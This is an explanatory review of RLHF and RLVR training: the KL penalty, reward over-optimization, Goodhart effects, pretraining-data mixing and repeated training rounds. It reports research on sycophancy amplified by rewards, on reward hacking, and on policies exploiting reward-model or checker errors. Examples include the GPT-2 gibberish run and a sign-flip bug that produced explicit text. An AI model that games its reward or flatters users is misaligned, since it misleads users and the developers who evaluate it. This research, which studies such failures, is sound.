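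A strong penalty also has a drawback, since it preserves any imbalance in the reference model. If labelers are evenly split between two answers and the reference model favors one of them 99 to 1, the best policy also favors it 99 to 1, regardless of β. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, raise the same problem for RLVR, where all correct answers may earn the same reward. When they do, lowering β does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe lost variety as a result of the objective itself under common settings, not of a failure to optimize it.

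"Designed to collapse" is too strong as a general description of the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that, in a simplified planning task, a KL term preserves some of the original model's variety but lowers training accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the optimum is narrower than the range of human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers themselves. The formula also doesn't show where a bias in the reward came from. *Verbalized Sampling* points to the preference data, and finds that annotators' preference for familiar text plays a central role in the loss of variety.

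### Approval-seeking and sycophancy

Another common argument is that RLHF makes chatbots too agreeable because people reward agreement. This argument does not depend on leaving out the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the penalized objective and defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message states or implies.

Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing with the false belief. Let m_agree be the average of exp(reward/β) among its agreeing answers, and m_correct the same average among its correcting answers. Using β as above (theirs is the inverse), the increase in agreement under the best policy is:

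p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. The best policy then agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5. The penalty limits the increase but does not reverse it. When scores vary within each group, whether agreement rises or falls can depend on β, because a weaker penalty gives more weight to a few agreeing answers with very high scores.

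The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but that holds only if the penalty is strong enough. If agreement earns one more point of reward, a model that agrees 0.1% of the time goes to 0.3% at β = 1, but to 96% at β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward advantage of agreeing answers to the labelers. They measure how strongly labelers favor an agreeing answer over a correcting one in log-odds, averaged over pairs of such answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labelers' preferences, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. A labeler might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because the labeler shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when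 the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they do not test this.

The researchers did test how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a mistaken user belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and reduced it on the others.

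This supports a narrower claim than "RLHF makes models sycophantic". On most of the tested prompts, the reward favored correction. The test also selected among finished answers instead of varying β in training, although a PPO-trained model from the same study was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. In the theory, reweighting answers by their scores is enough to produce the effect, whether or not the model wants approval.

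Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would prevent the increase, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of agreeing answers. The ordinary KL penalty cannot target agreement this way because it measures only distance from the reference model. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they leave testing the correction to future work.

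### Reward errors with heavy tails

The worked example shows how the KL penalty can reduce over-optimization. An error of 3 points multiplies the weight of the gibberish by exp(3/β). The damage stays small if bad answers with large errors are rare enough in the reference model to offset that multiplier.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as an answer's true quality plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper studies what happens when large errors are not rare enough, specifically when the error distribution is heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

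"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, while its KL divergence from the reference model stays as close to zero as one likes. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality is not heavy-tailed, that policy's answers are on average no better than the reference model's.

The proof uses a policy that makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the reference model's probability of an answer scoring above x is 1/x³, so it scores above 10,000 one time in a trillion. The new policy scores that high one time in a thousand. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02, so at β = 1 the penalty is about 0.02 points. If the probability fell as e^(−x) instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the penalty for the same change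 would be about 10 points and would cancel nearly all of the gain.

The formula for P* also fails when the tails are heavy. The sum Z becomes infinite for every value of β, however large, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

The result is different when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, answers keep getting better as the penalty weakens. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice, because reward models get over-optimized in experiments even though the ones they tested looked light-tailed. They suspect that answers with large errors tend to be worse in other ways.

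In tests of two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with light tails. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is far from the catastrophic case, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

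The theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the problem, so it cannot arise in RLVR when a checker returns only 0 or 1. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect reward models. Adding the penalty to the diagram would therefore correct readers' idea of the objective, but could also make them falsely confident that reward errors are under control.

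### Where real training departs from the formula

P* is the best of all possible policies, but a real network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards that mark an answer as either valid or invalid. When β is small and the network can't represent P*, even a slight advantage in validity outweighs closeness to the original model. Training then tends toward narrow policies that reliably produce a few valid answers, although P* would have kept more variety.

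The policy also learns only from the answers it samples during training. Ziegler and colleagues sampled about two million in one run, so an answer with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear unless training on similar answers first made it more likely. This offers some protection against extreme reward errors, with or without a KL penalty. Stopping early has a similar effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a set distance.

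β may not even be a fixed number. Lambert explains that Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β during training to stay near it, by up to 2% at each update. When the policy drifted too far, β increased, and when it stayed too close, β decreased. A single value of β in the formula does not describe such a run from start to finish.

For InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining data adds a term to the objective. If some of the pretraining text continues one of the training prompts, this term directly favors that continuation, and the best policy no longer has the simple form of P*. Other pretraining text affects the answers indirectly, because the network uses the same weights for everything it writes, whereas the derivation of P* treats each prompt separately. P* is therefore the solution for the "PPO" models that Ouyang and colleagues trained without mixing, but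 not for InstructGPT.

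## Experiments that weaken or remove the KL penalty

The bare three-step diagram implies that the policy simply maximizes the reward model's score. Experiments with strong, weak and missing KL penalties test this description. It is wrong for the RLHF of 2019 to 2022, although one careful experiment suggests that the penalty matters less than having some limit on optimization. The description is nearly accurate for many reasoning models since 2025.

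### Gibberish and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without the penalty on a task with a known reward. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers and scored each story continuation by how positive it sounded. In the published samples, the unpenalized policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same string of words, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly". The average score was about 8, meaning the classifier assigned a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

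A second run replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The output became more varied but was still gibberish. To produce readable text, the training also had to keep the policy close to ordinary language.

A reader relying on the bare diagram would correctly predict the first run, in which the policy found one high-scoring text and repeated it, but would be misled about the models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on human judgments, all of which had a KL penalty. For the positive-sentiment task, the researchers adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Labelers preferred that model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

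Because the researchers knew the classifier's reward, they could also estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence. Their policies were still well short of that estimate after two million sampled answers, but longer training closed most of the gap.

In one unplanned experiment, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labelers liked least. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language. The most likely explanation is that one reversal changed the sign of the whole adjusted reward, including the penalty, and another changed the penalty back. Otherwise, training would have rewarded the policy for drifting away from the reference model.

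The labelers were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but the policy soon produced only such text, even when the story opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

Training with a reversed reward produced text that was fluent and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad", where a reader of the bare diagram would have expected nonsense. The KL penalty kept the text coherent but did not correct the reversed reward.

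### Human judgments of heavily optimized summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested what happens as the penalty weakens. The researchers trained policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

The summaries improved with light optimization. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

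One of the policies reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so this is more than five nats per token. The policy typically gave each token it wrote over 150 times the probability that the SFT model would have given it.

The weakest penalty did not give the best summaries, although a reader of the bare diagram would expect it to, since the diagram shows a high score as the only aim of training. The problem also arises without a learned reward model. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

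### The over-optimization curves

Human judgments are too expensive to trace this rise and fall in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model and treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

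They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. The fitted curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1).

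If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 2.2, when the KL divergence is about 55 nats, and returns to zero at about 400 nats. Whatever the values of a and b, the curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, so a developer who stops somewhat late still keeps much of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at the starting point, so it probably doesn't hold for very small changes.

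Larger proxies had a smaller b, so policies could gain more from them before the gold score declined. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The method can therefore over-optimize even though it is derived from the penalized objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore cannot use the Gao curves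 to determine how far a given dataset allows a policy to move.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained nearly all their reinforcement learning policies with no KL penalty. In one set of runs, they varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each.

Policies trained with and without a penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from their starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance. The researchers compare this effect to early stopping, because a developer could get the same result by ending an unpenalized run at the right moment. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

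This is the strongest experimental reason to think that omitting the penalty from the diagram is less serious than it looks. A reader who imagines PPO with no penalty but stopped in time would have the right idea of how good the answers can get. But the diagram also omits a stopping rule, so the reader has no reason to think that more training could make the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's restriction on how much the policy changes in one update also slowed the drift from the starting point, and it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though the researchers do not know why. The gold reward model has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may make some of the same errors. The test measured average quality, so it does not show whether a penalized policy keeps more variety than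 one whose training stopped early.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

Many developers have removed the KL penalty from RLVR. An early example is *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt and normally includes a KL penalty.

*DAPO* removes the KL penalty, arguing that the restriction "is not necessary" when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far, but learning to reason at length may require moving it a long way. The reward in *DAPO* is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, with a deduction for excessive length. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the wider argument for removal is that the penalty is too conservative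 for long reasoning.

DAPO's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without the KL penalty. It scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's comparable model had scored 47 after twice as many training steps. A plain GRPO run scored 30, and the developers report the score after adding each of five changes, which do not include removing the KL penalty. The result shows that a strong reasoning model can be trained without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

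A more direct test comes from *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recipe for training agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Lambert, one of the researchers, reports in the regularization lecture that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. The team left the penalty out, and their 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such agents.

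Without the penalty, that project still constrained training. Training was stable when the agent took fewer than five turns and became less stable above about 10. Lambert attributes such problems to drift between the version of the model that writes the answers and the version being trained. The recipe therefore ignores tokens to which the two versions assign very different probabilities. This limits mismatches during training, but the model can still move far from its starting point over a long run.

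The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward is easy to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) accept that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. But they warn that when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model judge, training without the penalty risks reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores for unintended behavior. They instead steer training away from solutions where small changes in the model cause large changes in the reward. This did better than a KL penalty in their experiments.

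Checkers can be wrong too. Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect their terminal tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% gave away the answer. They repaired the faulty tasks before training. A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for those repairs because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, it limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if the reference model rarely cheats and the policy stays close to that model.

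### Reasoning models that keep or reset it

Other developers still needed a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the researchers tried removing it when training a model to answer spatial questions, and training easily collapsed. A β of just 0.0001 fixed the problem. They suggest that the nature of the task may explain the collapse.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a GRPO run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, that collapsed despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The reward fell to zero around step 900. The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty controls the average drift but does not stop individual answers from causing harmful updates. A strong enough penalty did stabilize another training objective in the same paper, but the researchers tried only one coefficient with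 GRPO, so these results do not give a general rule for how large β has to be.

Some experiments that seem to support the InstructGPT penalty test a different kind of KL term. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without its KL term when the model was rewarded only at the end of a task. But those models were trained from scratch, so there was no SFT model to stay near. The term compared the policy with the recent version that had generated the training answers, so it worked more like PPO's limit on single updates.

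*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the KL penalty to preserve variety, stabilize training and reduce overfitting to misleading rewards, but replaced the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. It did this because the KL term began to dominate as training went on, and the policy almost stopped changing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that without such resets, this kind of training stalls after a few hundred steps.

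Ackermann and colleagues found that resets also improved RLHF results on the Reddit summarization task and led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. With resets, the penalty limits drift from each reference model only until the next reset, so over a series of resets the policy can move as far from the original SFT model as training pushes it. A diagram with one frozen reference model would be as misleading for these recipes as a diagram with none.

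### Staying close without a penalty

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty caused less forgetting than SFT, although removing the penalty might be expected to make a reasoning model forget much of what it knew. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success or failure. To make the comparison fair, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

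Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their performance on older, unrelated tasks barely changed. SFT produced similar gains on the new task but substantial losses on others, with the largest in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 15% and by method C 5%, and otherwise gets it wrong. Reinforcing its correct answers in proportion to how often it gives them would raise these rates to 60%, 30% and 10%, at a KL divergence from the starting model of log 2, about 0.7 nats. SFT on a textbook that uses only method C would make the model use C every time, at a KL divergence of log 20, about 3 nats. Both models would always be right, but the second would have moved much further from the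 starting model.

The paper proves a version of this for a simplified setting where the reward only scores outputs as right or wrong. In that setting, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct policy closest to its starting point.

Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions:

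| Method | Learns from its own answers | Learns from wrong answers | Drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Small |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Large |
| SFT | No | No | Large |

The difference in forgetting came from the source of the answers. In a small image-classification experiment, the researchers also calculated which set of correct labels required the least change from the original model. SFT on those labels preserved even more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did, so SFT does not always cause more forgetting.

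How far a model had diverged from its original version on the new task also predicted how much it forgot. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers could not explain why it disrupts older skills, and they did not test the largest models.

Later and parallel tests support the pattern less strongly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO drifted less and forgot less than SFT, but drift and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52, and more drift did not always mean more forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns from another's probabilities. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected forgetting more than the source of the answers did. At the same learning rate, training on the model's own answers usually caused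 slightly more forgetting. This challenges the general claim that on-policy data protects knowledge, though distillation has no right-or-wrong reward.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that even the explicit KL penalty usually measures drift only on prompts from the current task, so it prevents forgetting only if those prompts resemble those from earlier tasks. A model could stay close to its reference on mathematics problems and still change how it translates French.

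*RL's Razor* uses "close" in a relative sense, comparing reinforcement learning with SFT at similar performance, so its finding can be true alongside the argument in *DAPO* that reasoning models can move far from where they began. The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a penalty also learned from its own samples, yet it ended up producing gibberish. The type of reward probably explains much of the difference. A right-or-wrong reward stops pushing the policy to change once every answer is correct, whereas a classifier or reward model can always score some stranger text a little higher.

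### Where the bare diagram is right and wrong

The table compares what a reader might conclude from the bare diagram with the evidence for two kinds of training.

| Belief | RLHF of 2019 to 2022 | RLVR without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is all that training maximizes | Wrong, because the KL penalty is part of the objective | Mostly right |
| Nothing limits how far the policy moves | Wrong | Right about an explicit limit on total drift, but other rules limit individual updates |
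| More optimization gives better answers | Wrong after a certain point | Right only as far as the checker is reliable and training stays stable |
| The policy will end up repeating one high-scoring text | Wrong for the penalized models, right for the unpenalized GPT-2 run | Usually wrong, although some runs collapse |

The third row describes the most serious error for RLHF because it concerns whether the answers get better or worse. It is also the error that showing a stopping rule in the diagram could correct just as effectively as showing a KL penalty.

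Figure 2 shows a reward model where RLVR uses a checker, so even with the second column it is not a good diagram of newer systems.

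## Pretraining-data mixing, repeated rounds and data filtering in experiments and recipes

Researchers have tested the KL penalty many times, but they have tested the other three parts missing from Figure 2 less. The InstructGPT researchers published detailed measurements of the effect of pretraining-data mixing. The most detailed experiment on repeated rounds used small models and simulated labelers. Developers often describe data filtering at length without showing what happens when they leave it out.

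### What mixing repaired in InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning on customers' requests changes the same weights that the network uses for everything else. A model can therefore get better at following instructions while losing skills that the requests rarely require. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and worry that it gives developers a reason to use less aligned models.

To remedy this, the researchers mixed pretraining text into PPO training. At each step, they multiplied the weight changes from pretraining text by a coefficient, γ = 27.8, and added them to the changes from PPO. The policy generated about 256,000 answers during training, and the researchers used eight pretraining examples for each answer, or about two million in all. The KL penalty had a coefficient of β = 0.02, but γ and β multiply different quantities, so their sizes don't show whether the pretraining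 text or the KL penalty had more influence.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO without mixing | PPO with mixing (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading that requires reasoning with numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
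| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and HellaSwag and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. It recovered less on DROP when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO without mixing scored 13.1, and InstructGPT, which used mixing, scored 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so most of that loss probably came from imitating demonstrations, before reinforcement learning began.

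Mixing in pretraining data did not change labelers' preferences much, although the larger models with mixing did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Anyone who judged the models only by labelers' ratings would therefore have missed both the damage and the repair.

Mixing also reduced PPO's gains in truthfulness, a drawback that gets less attention. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study gave true answers 31% of the time in a standard question format. PPO raised this to 55%, and PPO with mixing brought it back down to 30%. The largest model rose from 28% to 76% with PPO and kept most of that gain with mixing, at 71%. On one measure of social bias, PPO changed GPT-3's score and mixing restored it almost exactly. These results suggest that mixing pulls a model back toward GPT-3's behavior in general, including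 some behavior that the developers were trying to change.

### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

The KL penalty and pretraining-data mixing both hold the policy near an earlier model, but Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not replace mixing in their 1.3-billion-parameter model. With mixing turned off and the penalty measured against GPT-3 itself, they raised β as far as 2.0, or 100 times its usual value. The model still did not fully recover on DROP and SQuAD, and its reward fell sharply. With mixing, a γ of 20 or more restored the same model's performance on both, and its reward fell much less.

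This is likely because the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts. More than 96% of these were in English, and most were requests for things like stories, ideas and explanations. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of language, so it exercises skills that the prompts do not.

Mixing could not replace the penalty either. When the researchers varied the penalty's coefficient, β, with mixing turned on, labelers rated the results poorly at both 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping. The InstructGPT models trained for a set number of answers, so a run without a penalty might have done better if it had ended sooner.

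Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time. With four pretraining examples per answer instead of eight, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. With 32 examples, labelers' ratings seemed to improve in early trials, but training took several times as long. Mixing also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller models failed above a certain learning rate.

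Even with pretraining data mixed in, the performance losses could return. When the researchers doubled the length of training for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

Figure 2 omits pretraining-data mixing from column 1 as well as column 3. The researchers mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised fine-tuning that prepared models for PPO, though this had little effect on later performance.

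### Later evidence on the alignment tax

Other developers found that they could avoid the tax without mixing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained chat assistants of many sizes. Their small models scored worse after this training on a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better when the prompt contained no solved examples and about the same when it contained some. The researchers call these gains "alignment bonuses" and warn that studying only small models could mislead people about large ones.

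Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest InstructGPT model trained without mixing had 175 billion parameters and its test scores fell sharply. The two teams mostly used different tests, and Bai and colleagues did not report results for DROP, SQuAD or French translation, where InstructGPT's losses were largest. Both teams used HellaSwag. With no solved examples in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter assistant improved on it, while GPT-3's score fell from 78.1 to 74.3 after PPO without mixing.

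Supervised fine-tuning may account for part of this difference. InstructGPT's SFT model had already fallen to 75.3 on HellaSwag, while Bai and colleagues had no comparable stage. They first trained the model to behave as if it always had a helpful prompt, then went straight to reinforcement learning. This would fit the later finding that SFT usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which learns from the model's own answers. *Retaining by Doing* adds that those answers may not need to be completely fresh. Sampling a new batch at the start of each pass through the data may also reduce forgetting, and do so more efficiently.

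Reinforcement learning can still make a model forget within the subject it is practicing. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test problems during training on tasks that include mathematics and coding. Under standard training, the model's success rate on some problems fell and did not recover. Replay, which means returning to earlier material during training, preserved more of the early successes and let the model solve a wider range of problems when it had up to 128 attempts at each. Pretraining-data mixing shares this basic idea, but the forgetting here occurs within one subject, so a test of French translation would not detect it in a model that is learning mathematics.

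### Whether developers still use mixing

InstructGPT's version of mixing did not become a standard part of later recipes, though related methods exist. Lambert's textbook describes one for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so its objective can improve even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Adding a next-token prediction term for the preferred answer counteracts this. The term resembles InstructGPT's but uses preferred answers from the comparisons instead of pretraining text.

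At least one large open model from 2025 was trained with a method closer to the original. Its developers added a next-token prediction loss during reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting, but calculated it on hand-selected examples.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a newer report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a formula for its reinforcement learning objective that contains neither a pretraining term nor a KL penalty. Xiaomi's developers combine general text with more specialized material earlier, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called mid-training. The material includes records of AI agents at work, code, images, video and audio.

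The belief that the final stage of chatbot training uses only judgments and rewards is therefore wrong for InstructGPT but right for *MiMo-V2.6*.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from comparisons of answers that an earlier model wrote. As the policy changes during training, it starts to write answers unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

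Suppose the SFT model never began an answer about the moon landing by praising the question. Then labelers would never have compared an answer with such praise to one without it. If the reward model happened to score praise highly, the policy would learn to praise the question, and nothing in column 3 of the diagram would correct it. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy lets labelers see the praise and mark it down.

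A related problem is that early models rarely write very good answers, so the reward model's training data has few examples of the quality that the policy is being trained to reach.

Bai and colleagues measured how long a reward model stays reliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimization. Larger reward models were more robust. This test can miss errors that both halves share, so a reward model may become unreliable earlier than the test shows.

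### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers responded by collecting data and retraining in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers talked to a model and picked the better of two possible replies at each turn. About once a week, the team used the new choices to retrain the reward model and the policy, then gave crowdworkers the updated policy to talk to. Before these rounds, the team had collected two batches of data, one from the initial models and one in which an early reward model had selected the best of several replies.

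Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants to those trained only on the fixed dataset. The weekly process also produced better data, with many more replies at the high end of the scale. Because later models had more data as well as fresher data, the researchers also ran a comparison that held dataset size constant, which they present as evidence that the updates themselves helped.

Bai and colleagues published this work a month after InstructGPT. Their method repeated training in rounds, which would need a return arrow that Figure 2 lacks, and it skipped the supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations shown in column 1. A reader who used the InstructGPT diagram to understand Anthropic's assistant would have missed the repeated rounds because the diagram omits them. They would also have wrongly assumed that the assistant was fine-tuned on demonstrations, but that mistake wouldn't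 have come from an omission.

### A simulation of four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studies repeated rounds under more controlled conditions. As in the work by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model replaced the labelers and supplied the "true" scores. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected simulated judgments for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

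In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed once its KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200 nats, and ended up lower than at the start. By the fourth round, policies could reach that divergence and still have a positive score. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth in every version of the method the researchers used.

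Comparisons of recent answers were more useful than the same number of comparisons of old ones. When the researchers trained each reward model on only the newest comparisons, a fourth-round model had no more data than a first-round one, yet repeated rounds still did much better than a single round. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, which is consistent with the extra data also helping.

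The results also depended on where each round of policy training began. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Moving the starting point only part of the way toward the latest policy produced steady improvement but did not catch up with restarting from the SFT model.

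Adding a return arrow to Figure 2 could therefore mislead readers in a new way, by suggesting that a single model improves with each pass through the loop. In the most reliable version of the simulation, the comparisons accumulated, but the policy returned to its starting point every round. According to the same researchers, Bai and colleagues also restarted their policy each round.

The simulation used much smaller models than those in any commercial chatbot, and its simulated labeler had none of the fatigue or changes of opinion that affect human labelers. Its finding about the order of the methods is more likely to carry over than its finding that gains fade after three rounds.

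### Rounds in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used repeated rounds on a far larger scale. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe each Llama 2 round as rejection sampling followed by PPO. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with simpler methods and ran six rounds of the following steps:

1. Train a reward model.
2. Select high-scoring answers through rejection sampling.
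3. Fine-tune the model to imitate those answers.
4. Apply direct preference optimization.

Each round of Llama 3's post-training started from the best models of the previous round. The reward model only filtered answers, so the process contained nothing like the loop in column 3 of Figure 2.

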